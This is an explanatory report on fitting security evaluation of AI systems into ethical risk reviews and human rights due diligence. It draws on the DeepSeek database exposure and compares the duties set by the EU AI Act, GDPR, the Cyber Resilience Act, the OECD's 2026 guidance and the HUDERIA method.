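# Security Evaluation of AI Systems in Ethical Risk Review and Human Rights Due Diligence

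## What a security evaluation adds to a human rights review

A security evaluation is a structured examination of how well an AI system resists, detects and recovers from deliberate attack. An organisation can carry one out just to protect its own property, or as part of a wider review of the harm the system could do to people. Some organisations call that wider review an ethical risk review, which assesses harm to people and society, often through a questionnaire or an impact assessment. Others call it human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which an organisation identifies, prevents, tracks, reports and helps remedy its harm to human rights. In either case, the evaluation first produces technical findings about passwords, models and databases, and somebody then has to work out what those findings mean for people.

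### The open DeepSeek database

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, examined the public-facing network of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had just become famous for its R1 model. They found about 30 subdomains, most of them harmless, and two unusual open ports that led to a database with no password. Anyone with a browser could query it. One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of internal services. The researchers had found the database within minutes, and DeepSeek closed it promptly once Wiz reported it.

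A reviewer can ask separately what DeepSeek lost and what happened to the people whose chats were in the logs. Wiz's account covers the company in much more detail. An intruder with those keys and that control over the database might have moved further into DeepSeek's systems and, depending on the configuration, copied passwords and files from the server. Commercial damage is harder to find. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that downloads rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release, but growth on that scale has many causes, so the figure does not isolate the leak's effect.

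Wiz called the exposure a critical risk to users as well as to DeepSeek, but reported almost nothing about those users. For ethical reasons, its researchers stopped at listing the database tables. They did not report who the users were, what they had written, whether DeepSeek warned them, or whether anyone else had got in earlier.

A leak a year later gives some idea of what such logs contain. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a misconfigured storage service let a researcher reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of an app called Chat & Ask AI. Some users had asked it how to kill themselves painlessly or to write suicide notes, and others had asked how to make methamphetamine. The size of the leak is uncertain. The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an entry in its AI incident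 monitor with a machine-written summary, puts it at 406 million records from more than 18 million users. Neither count shows which users would be in trouble if a parent, an employer or the police read their messages.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort failures by which property the system loses. prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems (CEN and CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), takes its definitions of the three usual properties from the international vocabulary of information security.

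Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people, organisations and processes authorised to have it. The right to privacy depends on it most directly, as the chat logs show.

Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. Someone could tamper with the data behind a system that sorts job applications so that it marks down applicants from one ethnic group. This would violate those applicants' right to equal treatment, even if no confidential information leaked.

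Availability means that an authorised user can reach and use the system on demand. If an attack shuts down the system a benefits office uses to pay claims, people may go without the money they live on, which undermines their right to social security even if nobody has read or altered any records.

A single flaw can threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability. Wiz reported that the exposed DeepSeek database allowed full control over database operations, and a person with that control may be able to change or delete records as well as read them.

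In *Artificial Insecurity*, the digital rights organisation Access Now applies the same triad to language models, but more broadly. It counts the spread of low-quality machine-written content among the threats to integrity, and the concentration of the market in a few companies among the threats to availability. A human rights review may well have to deal with both, but a security evaluation will not find them because both can happen without an attacker.

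### The steps of due diligence

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, are the common reference for what companies owe to people, though they are not binding law. Under Principle 17, companies should carry out due diligence continuously, since risks change as a business changes. Under Principle 18, a company identifies and assesses its effects on human rights, drawing on human rights expertise and consulting the people it may affect. Under Principle 19, it assigns responsibility and a budget for acting on the findings. What it must do depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is linked to it only through a business partner. Under Principle 20, the company tracks whether its response works, and under Principle 21 it communicates that response externally.

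*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), the official guide to interpreting the Principles, calls this kind of harm an adverse impact, which occurs when an action removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy their human rights. An impact is actual if it has happened or is happening, and potential if it could happen. Companies have to prevent or mitigate potential impacts and remedy actual ones, so the gap in the DeepSeek account affects what the users were owed. They were owed better security in either case, and also a remedy if the server's access records show that a stranger read their chats before Wiz found the server.

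The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, applies the same process to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* of February 2026. Its framework, which is voluntary, has six steps:

1. Embed responsible business conduct in policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess the actual and potential adverse impacts of operations, products and services.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate those impacts.
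4. Track implementation and results.
5. Communicate how the enterprise addresses its impacts.
6. Provide for remediation, or cooperate in it, where appropriate.

The OECD intends companies to carry out the numbered steps at the same time and to repeat them. A security evaluation belongs mainly to step 2, where the OECD suggests that companies that develop or operate AI identify risks to their systems' security. One method is adversarial robustness testing, in which testers give a model inputs designed to make it fail. A second evaluation after a repair can also serve step 4, as evidence of whether the repair worked.

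### Severity and salience

No company can address every impact at once, so under the Guiding Principles it should begin with the most severe. Severity depends on the gravity of the harm (scale), its reach, usually measured by the number of people affected (scope), and the limits on restoring those people to a position at least as good as the one they had before (irremediable character). Under the UN guide, compensation counts only to the extent that it can achieve that restoration. Harm from leaked conversations is hard to remedy by this standard, because compensating a user whose suicidal messages a colleague has read does not make the colleague forget them.

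Under the commentary to Principle 24, severity is also relative to the other impacts a company has identified, so ranking security findings only against each other is not enough. The company may have to decide whether to address an open database before a biased model or the working conditions of the people who label the training data.

A salient risk is a risk to people that ranks high on both severity and likelihood, whatever it would cost the organisation. Sources differ slightly on how to combine the two. The United Nations guide gives the most weight to severity and sometimes uses probability to help decide what to deal with first, while the OECD has companies consider severity and likelihood together. This difference matters more for attacks than for most hazards, because the probability of an attack depends on what a person decides to do and can change overnight when a new group of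 users makes a system worth attacking. A method that relies mainly on severity is less affected by a wrong guess about what that person will do.

### Security as an ethical criterion

Ethical risk reviews came to include security separately. In April 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The guidelines contain seven requirements, and one of them, technical robustness and safety, includes resilience to attack. The group linked this requirement to the ethical principle of preventing harm, which gave a moral reason for security, long an engineering requirement with a commercial reason. The guidelines came with a list of questions for developers, including some about the forms of attack to which a system could be vulnerable.

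*Security*, a recommendation from the EU-funded research project SHERPA on the ethics of AI and big data, argues that most safeguards for ethics and human rights in AI rely on technical systems working as they should, so a successful attack on the system can disable the safeguard too. For example, a welfare office might promise that a person will check every refusal of benefits. If an intruder can alter the file the caseworker sees, the caseworker will approve the wrong decisions in good faith. The recommendation therefore treats security as necessary for AI systems to be reliable and as an enabler of the other safeguards. It calls for a separate threat analysis for each system because different systems need different protection.

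This explains why a questionnaire should have a line for security, but not how the person filling it in should measure a security risk. Information security is the obvious place to look for a method, but it developed to address a different kind of loss.

### Harm to the organisation and harm to people

CEN and CENELEC define cybersecurity risk for an AI system as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident. They have the evaluator combine the size of the loss with its probability. The definition does not specify who bears the loss, but a note to it, based on the international vocabulary, describes threats that exploit a vulnerability "and thereby cause harm to an organization".

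In their introduction, the drafters list harm to safety, health and fundamental rights among the possible results of an attack. They also carry over the EU AI Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and they state that the standard does not replace other requirements for protecting fundamental rights. But an evaluator who works from the cybersecurity definition will estimate loss and disruption, and that estimate does not have to account for the people described in the data.

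Due diligence starts with the people who may be harmed. The guidelines behind the OECD's framework define risk as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society, which the OECD calls an "outward-facing approach to risk". The commentary to Principle 17 allows a company to include due diligence in its ordinary risk management, provided it covers risks to rights-holders as well as material risks to the company. A security evaluation that considers only loss and disruption to the company does not meet that condition, however good the testing was.

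A hypothetical case shows how much the two measures can differ. A town council runs a chatbot that helps residents find emergency housing, and a flaw lets any user read other users' chats. Forty of the chats come from people who have left a violent partner and typed in where they are staying.

| Whose harm | What the evaluator counts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The council's | Forty records, no interruption of service, half a day's repair | Low |
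| The residents' | Danger of violence to forty people, who cannot make an address secret again | High |

A security incident can also rank high as a business loss but low as a human rights harm. A thief who copies the model a retailer uses to forecast demand for garden furniture may destroy the value of years of investment without affecting anyone's rights.

Harm to people can lead to fines, lawsuits and lost customers for the company, so many managers would argue that the two kinds of risk are ultimately the same. The UN guide separates them but describes them as increasingly related. Harm to people becomes a loss for the company only where someone discovers the harm, traces it to the company and has the means to make the company pay. A woman in hiding would struggle to do any of that, so a council that waits for her complaint before raising the rank of the flaw will act too late.

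### Secure systems that violate rights

Even if security is necessary to protect rights, it is not sufficient, as DeepSeek again illustrates. According to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, South Korea's data protection authority found in April 2025 that the company had sent users' personal information to companies in China and the United States without their consent, and had also passed on the content of their prompts. DeepSeek sent the data itself, so a password on the database would not have prevented the transfers.

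Other regulators' complaints were mostly of this kind. Christakis and Raj group the data protection concerns under five headings: opaque privacy policies, flows of data to China, the use of personal data for training without a clear legal basis, weak protection for children, and the lack of a representative in the EU. Only the flows to China raised a question about security duties, and they also raised one about the rules on international transfers.

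Sometimes the harm comes from the customer's intended use of the system. In one OECD scenario, a company buys an AI tool to monitor warehouse workers through cameras, emails and internal messages, and uses its analysis to dismiss those it suspects of organising a union. Such a tool could pass every attack test. Better security would protect the workers' messages from outsiders, but it would not prevent the dismissals.

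Protective measures can themselves intrude on people. Where an attack could cause substantial harm, SHERPA recommends monitoring a system's inputs in real time, with human analysts available for cases the software cannot judge. For a chatbot, those inputs include anything people confide to it. Access Now opposes a related technique, automatically scanning content on a person's device before an encrypted service sends it, because this weakens the encryption and gives attackers a new way in. If a council decided to protect its housing chatbot by having staff read suspicious messages, it would need to ask the residents' question again about its own staff.

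## Who has to carry out the evaluation, and under which rules

Suppose the town council bought its housing chatbot from a software company. Under EU law, the company would be the provider because it developed the system and supplies it under its own name. The council would be the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Either could have looked for the flaw that exposed residents' chats, but their legal duties differ. EU regulations bind both directly, while directives and treaties apply to them only through national governments. The OECD's guidance is not binding, but it covers attacks on AI in more detail than most of the laws.

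### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and access to essential services. Annex I lists product safety laws, and AI used as a safety component in a product covered by those laws, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. The council's chatbot would fall outside both groups if it only told residents where the shelters were. If the council used it to decide who qualified for emergency housing, it would probably fall under Annex III.

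Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures until the remaining (residual) risk is acceptable. Article 9 does not mention attackers, but the provider must consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems interact, and cybersecurity is one of them. A provider that finds a way to corrupt its own system can therefore hardly leave that out of its analysis of risks to fundamental rights. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, and a council's careless handling of staff passwords would be largely beyond the provider's control.

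The security requirement itself is in Article 15. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks of several kinds:

- data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data
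- model poisoning, in which someone manipulates a pre-trained component
- evasion, in which someone crafts an input that makes the finished model go wrong
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information such as training data
- attacks on other flaws in the model.

These measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but Article 15 sets no minimum score that a system must reach. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, and harmonised standards are meant to add detail. In the meantime, two providers could test similar systems to very different depths and both believe they had complied.

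A reviewer also has to check what "robustness" means in a provider's test report. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use the word for resistance to unwanted changes in a model's outputs, whether or not an adversary caused them. In Article 15 of the Act, robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. A report of good robustness might therefore mean that the model coped with blurred photographs in tests that included no deliberate attacks.

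Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and requires public authorities to register. A deployer can meet all of these duties without testing the system for vulnerabilities.

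### When the duties begin

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

The Digital Omnibus delays Article 27, which requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The adopted text postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, except Article 6(5), and Article 27 is in Section 3. Since Article 27 concerns only Annex III systems, the assessment becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027. Some guides wrongly state that the delay does not apply to Article 27. Compliance Kit's *FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, for example, gives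 a start date of 2 August 2026, "NOT affected by the Digital Omnibus".

Many older systems will remain exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council added in a recital that a system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was on the market before that date. A bank could therefore start using a credit-scoring system in 2029 without having to carry out a rights assessment, provided that the supplier sold the first copy in 2026 and had not significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

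For some products, the security requirement may come from another law. Under the Omnibus, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission can limit specific AI Act requirements, including those in Articles 9 and 15, where product law gives at least equivalent protection. A reviewer of an AI medical device will therefore need to check both the AI Act and medical device law.

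### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. The credit-scoring entry in Annex III excludes AI that detects financial fraud, although the law firm Taylor Wessing included fraud detection in a summary of the duty. Most private employers are also outside Article 27, so a public hospital that uses a high-risk system to sift job applications has to carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain doing the same does not.

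Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:

1. the processes in which it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedures.

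The list in Article 27 does not mention attacks. The fourth item, which asks for specific risks of harm, covers them implicitly, since a person whose address a stranger can extract from a chatbot faces such a risk. But a council could complete all six items without considering attacks, by describing only the harms that arise when its system works normally. The article also requires no outside check. Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché la Fria diventa centrale per i diritti fondamentali* points out that the deployer assesses itself and only has to notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

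A good official template could prompt deployers to think about attacks. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has to produce one, but Agenda Digitale reported in spring 2026 that it had not done so. In July the lawmakers still said that the AI Office "shall develop" the template, and it appears not to have come out since.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights found that many developers, sellers and users of AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess or mitigate risks to fundamental rights systematically (FRA, 2025). Until the template arrives, they can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote together with ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The guide has five phases and a questionnaire, and is mainly for public authorities.

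### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The company that sold the chatbot probably did not train the underlying language model. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must evaluate their models, including through documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

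Effects on fundamental rights count as systemic risks only if they stem from the model's most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or scale. A flaw that endangers forty residents in one town would not qualify, even if an attacker exploited a weakness in the underlying model to reach them, so someone further along the supply chain has to find that risk.

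Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of which concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. So regulators can already ask the largest developers for security evidence under the AI Act, more than a year before they can demand it from the provider of an Annex III system.

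### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already imposes a binding security duty on organisations for most AI systems that handle personal data in the EU. The duty applies to the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 32 requires both to provide security appropriate to the risk to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons". The evaluator therefore has to begin with potential harm to people rather than the organisation's losses.

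Article 32 of the GDPR covers the confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of systems that process personal data. It also lists regular testing of the protective measures among the steps an organisation should take where appropriate. Leaving users' chats in a database without a password would be very hard to defend under this standard. An organisation cannot put off testing an AI system that handles personal data because of the AI Act's new dates.

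Article 35 adds a data protection impact assessment, which a controller must carry out before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Common DPIA Template* lists the minimum contents: a description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to individuals, and the measures to address those risks. If the risk remains high despite those measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. The European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, has published a draft template for the assessment, though controllers may use another method.

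The Digital Omnibus lets a deployer refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, in its fundamental rights impact assessment. This saves work but can carry gaps into the second document. Agenda Digitale notes that the data protection assessment deals only with personal data, while the AI Act's assessment covers all rights and all kinds of data. A council that dealt thoroughly with leaks in its first assessment may have written nothing about an attacker who makes the system refuse housing to eligible people.

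### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of hardware and software products sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the new date for Annex III systems. Manufacturers must design products with security appropriate to the risk, test them regularly and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period.

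If a high-risk AI system and its manufacturer's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. The European Parliament and Council have now copied this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act into Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible.

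Such a declaration does not prove that the system is safe for the people it serves. The provider must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements of Article 15 and analyse risks to rights under Article 9. Under a recital to the AI Act, manufacturers who take this route should consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, as relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so a deployer should ask whether the manufacturer considered these risks. Many AI tools will not come with a declaration, since software that runs purely as an online service often falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

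### The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive turns parts of the Guiding Principles into law for very large companies. As a directive, it binds companies only once member states have passed national laws to implement it. Amendments adopted in February 2026 narrowed it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and to non-EU companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU. These companies have until July 2029 to comply.

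The Directive has no separate security requirement. A company must identify and address adverse impacts in its own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities", and a security evaluation could be part of the evidence that it has done so. The OECD matches Articles 8 and 9 of the Directive with the second step of its own framework, which is where security testing belongs.

The Directive mostly does not cover harm from a product's use. Downstream, the chain of activities includes only business partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, so it excludes customers. A developer large enough to come under the Directive would have to consider a leak of chats from its own servers, because running them is part of its own operations, but not an attacker using a model it sold to a town to harm the town's residents. The Guiding Principles would expect it to consider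 both.

### The Framework Convention and Korean law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. The Convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it then binds only the parties that have ratified it. A reviewer should check the Council's treaty register for current ratifications before citing the Convention as an obligation.

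States that ratify the Convention must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention covers security only briefly, providing that measures to promote reliable AI could include requirements for adequate quality and security. It applies to public authorities and to private companies that act for them, while each state chooses how to address the risks from other companies. The Council of Europe's assessment method, HUDERIA, accompanies the Convention but is not binding.

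Outside Europe, South Korea has had a binding AI law, the AI Basic Act, since 22 January 2026. It requires operators of "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems, to have a risk management plan, human supervision and measures to protect users. They only have to make an effort to assess the AI's effect on fundamental rights in advance. Developers of models above a computing threshold must also identify and mitigate risks throughout the model's life. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

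### The OECD guidance

The OECD wrote its 2026 guidance to help multinational enterprises follow its earlier Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and AI Principles. The guidance is voluntary, but governments have committed to promoting the Guidelines and run offices, called National Contact Points, that handle complaints about companies that do not follow the Guidelines. The OECD says that obeying domestic law comes first and warns companies not to use the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance.

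The OECD guidance divides its audience by activity. Group 1 supplies inputs, including data, code, computing power, hardware and capital. Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates AI systems. Group 3 uses AI systems in its own operations, products and services, so it includes companies outside the technology sector, such as banks, manufacturers and shops. An enterprise may belong to more than one group. For example, a bank that adapts an existing model for its own purposes could also be in Group 2. Readers familiar with the AI Act may find the terms confusing, because the OECD treats "deploying" as a Group 2 activity that includes distributing a system to others, while most of the organisations that the AI Act calls deployers are Group 3 users.

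Under the OECD guidance, Group 2 does most of the security work. Step 2.2 covers in-depth assessment of the most significant risks. The OECD suggests adversarial robustness testing and mathematical guarantees, which are proofs that a model will stay within certain limits under stated conditions. It wants companies to consider risks that exist before release, such as model theft and misuse by insiders. It also recommends testing the measuring tools, since a faulty attack test can make a weak system look strong.

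Box 2.3 of the guidance sets out what to establish about the security of a model:

- How much access could an attacker have? Someone with "black box" access knows nothing about the model's workings, while someone with full transparency knows the model and its training data.
- In which phase could the attack happen, for example during training or during use?
- Is the attacker likely to be passive, only observing and drawing conclusions, or active?
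- Does the model depend on transferring data across borders?

For the housing chatbot, an evaluator might begin by considering a black-box attacker who targets the system while it is in use, because anyone in town can type a question into it. This is enough to plan a test, but it does not identify who would be harmed if the attack worked. The OECD recommends consulting affected people as a separate item within the same step, but gives little guidance on combining their knowledge with the test results. Its closest suggestion is to let some stakeholders take part in tests or review them, subject to business confidentiality.

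In Step 3.1, which covers protective measures, the OECD lists several for Group 2, including red teaming (testing in which people play the attacker) where the risk justifies it, protection of the model's weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and ways to deactivate a system that behaves contrary to its intended use. It suggests that Group 3 companies that use AI in products and services run their own tests where technically feasible. The EU's AI Act places no comparable expectation on deployers.

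Companies that work in several countries can use the guidance as an index to other frameworks. For example, the OECD points to separate parts on security and robustness in Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework for Step 3.

OECD Watch, a civil society network that lobbied for stronger text, was disappointed with the OECD's guidance. It approves of the six steps, the inclusion of companies that merely use AI, and the emphasis on consulting affected people. It mainly objects that the guidance does not list and illustrate the wide range of harms AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment and competition. It also objects that the OECD did not draw attention to governments' use and possible misuse of AI, and only hinted at the gaps in other laws and standards.

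The OECD omitted a list because it chose a "risk-agnostic approach" to keep the guidance from going out of date. It does give some examples, including a biased welfare system that ends financial aid for thousands of families. It advises companies to look at the political context in which customers use their systems and to consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights. It also acknowledges that other frameworks cover stakeholder engagement and remedy less fully, but does not name the worst of them.

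The first complaint is still strong for security evaluation. An engineer who has found that a model reveals its training data may have no background in human rights. A list linking leaks, manipulated decisions and outages to particular rights would help that engineer, and a new edition could have dealt with the ageing problem. OECD Watch expects the OECD to publish online models for specific risks and user groups, which might provide some of this guidance.

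### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | From when | Security | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Resistance to attack, appropriate to the risk | Management of risks to fundamental rights |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates | Use as instructed, monitoring, logs; no attack testing | Human oversight, information for workers |
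| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, certain credit and insurance deployers | 2 December 2027 | Only as a source of harm to people | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Adversarial testing, protection of model and infrastructure | Large-scale effects on fundamental rights |
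| GDPR, Articles 32 and 35 | Controllers; processors too for Article 32 | May 2018 | Security appropriate to the risk to people, with regular testing | Impact assessment where the risk is high |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Mainly 11 December 2027 | Secure design, testing, repair of vulnerabilities | No separate assessment |
| Due Diligence Directive | Very large companies, through national law | July 2029 | No separate requirement | Due diligence, but not for customers' use of products |
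| Framework Convention | States that ratify it | Once in force for that state | Possible requirements for quality and security | Management of risks to human rights |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developers and operators | 22 January 2026 | Risk management for high-impact AI and the largest models | Effort to assess effects in advance |
| OECD guidance | Nobody; addressed to multinational enterprises | February 2026 | Attack testing, red teaming, protection of models | Six-step due diligence |

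### The provider's evidence and the deployer's assessment

Under the AI Act, the provider evaluates the system's security and the deployer assesses the risk to people's rights. The provider records its tests and cybersecurity measures in technical documentation, which regulators can demand but deployers have no general right to see. Deployers get the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. VDE, a German electrotechnical association, notes that deployers must base their data protection impact assessment on these instructions. Article 27 likewise requires deployers to take the provider's information into account when they assess the risk to people's rights.

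The instructions may not give the council enough information. The provider might state in them that it tested the chatbot against attempts to read other users' chats and that few succeeded. The council would not learn whether a successful attempt required weeks of expert work or a single typed question, or whether it revealed whole addresses or fragments. The provider knows this but may not know that some residents are hiding from violent partners, so both could fulfil their duties and still miss the danger.

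The Digital Omnibus strengthened access to evidence, though mainly for other providers. A company that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, or substantially modifies a high-risk one, becomes the new provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Component suppliers must also agree in writing to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and access it needs, though most free and open-source components are exempt. The European Parliament and Council attached fines to these duties. An ordinary deployer that has to write a rights assessment does not gain this right of access.

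National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. An equality body investigating a housing system could therefore see test reports that the council never saw, though the harm might already have happened by then.

Data protection law gives some deployers additional rights. If the provider processes personal data on the council's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract under which the provider helps with security and impact assessments and allows audits. The council could use that contract to ask how an attacker might reach residents' chats. These rights concern the processing of personal data, so they may not cover every test of whether an attacker could change the model's decisions.

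Otherwise, the deployer has to negotiate with the developer for information. The OECD suggests that users of high-risk systems ask developers which significant risks they have identified, how they ranked them, how they addressed them, and how they track the results. If a developer will not publish this, the two can sign a confidentiality agreement, and the user can consult academic studies and civil society reports in the meantime. The OECD also recognises that only a handful of companies supply some parts of the AI industry, and that customers may find it difficult or impossible to leave them.

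A town council has little influence over a company of that size. It has somewhat more over the software firm that built the chatbot, most of it before the council signs the contract. In its tender, the council can tell bidders who will use the system and what a violent partner could do with an address. It can then require the winning bidder to disclose which attacks it tried, what access it had, and what information the system revealed, or to let the council's own testers attack the system.

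## Deciding which systems to examine and whom an attack could harm

A town council that buys a housing chatbot may already run a system that flags suspicious benefit claims and another that predicts how much printer paper its offices will need. It cannot pay testers to attack every system, so it has to choose. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. List the AI systems that the organisation builds, buys or uses.
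2. Screen each system with a short questionnaire.
3. Escalate the systems that could seriously harm people.
4. Map the people whom each escalated system could affect.
5. Write a threat model, which states who might attack the system, why, with what access and knowledge, and what they could reach.

A security team working alone might start at the fifth step and ask each system's owner what needs protecting. The earlier steps bring in people the owner may never have considered.

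### How organisations assess their systems now

Field evidence on current practice is scarce. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on interviews with 38 people, held between summer 2024 and early 2025. Eleven worked for providers, ten for deployers and five for organisations that were both, and the other twelve were experts. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, and focused on Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eighteen members of the public also gave their views on some of the uses.

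None of the providers or deployers took fundamental rights into account in a structured way when assessing risk. Most looked at data protection, technical matters, and legal or business risks, and some looked for bias. One deployer in employment had measured bias by age and gender but introduced no new process or policy as a result. One provider said it had not developed internal guidelines because customers had shown too little interest in rights.

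When interviewees did discuss rights, they mostly mentioned privacy and data protection, and sometimes non-discrimination and access to an effective remedy. They tended to overlook the rights closest to the purpose of their own systems:

| Area | Rights that no interviewee in the area mentioned |
|---|---|
| Education | Right to education |
| Employment | Freedom to choose an occupation and right to engage in work |
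| Law enforcement | Presumption of innocence and right of defence |
| Public benefits | Right to social security and social assistance |

When evaluating security, a team that thinks only of privacy will look for leaks and may never ask whether an attacker could lower a child's reading score or stop a family's benefits.

FRA warns that such a small sample cannot represent all providers and deployers. Many interviewees were still waiting for guidance on the AI Act, so practice may have improved since. But the agency had trouble finding people willing to talk, and those who agreed may well have been more careful than the rest.

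Interviewees who discussed the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk under the Act. An organisation that selects systems for examination by legal category alone could therefore miss a dangerous one because of a debatable reading of the law.

### The four elements of HUDERIA

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers a better basis for screening. HUDERIA is a method for assessing the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's Committee of Ministers approved the general Methodology in February 2025 and the Model, which contains lists of questions and examples, in February 2026. Public bodies and companies can both use HUDERIA, and they may change the order or take only the parts they need. It has four elements:

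1. In the context-based risk analysis (COBRA), a team gathers information about the system and its setting and makes a first judgement about whether AI is a suitable solution.
2. In the stakeholder engagement process, the team consults people whom the system may affect.
3. In the risk and impact assessment, it works out how each harm could happen and estimates its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.
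4. In the mitigation plan, it chooses measures, assigns responsibility for them and, where appropriate, arranges access to remedies.

The team then reviews its work throughout the system's life. The Council of Europe lists security vulnerabilities and new forms of misuse among the reasons to reopen an assessment.

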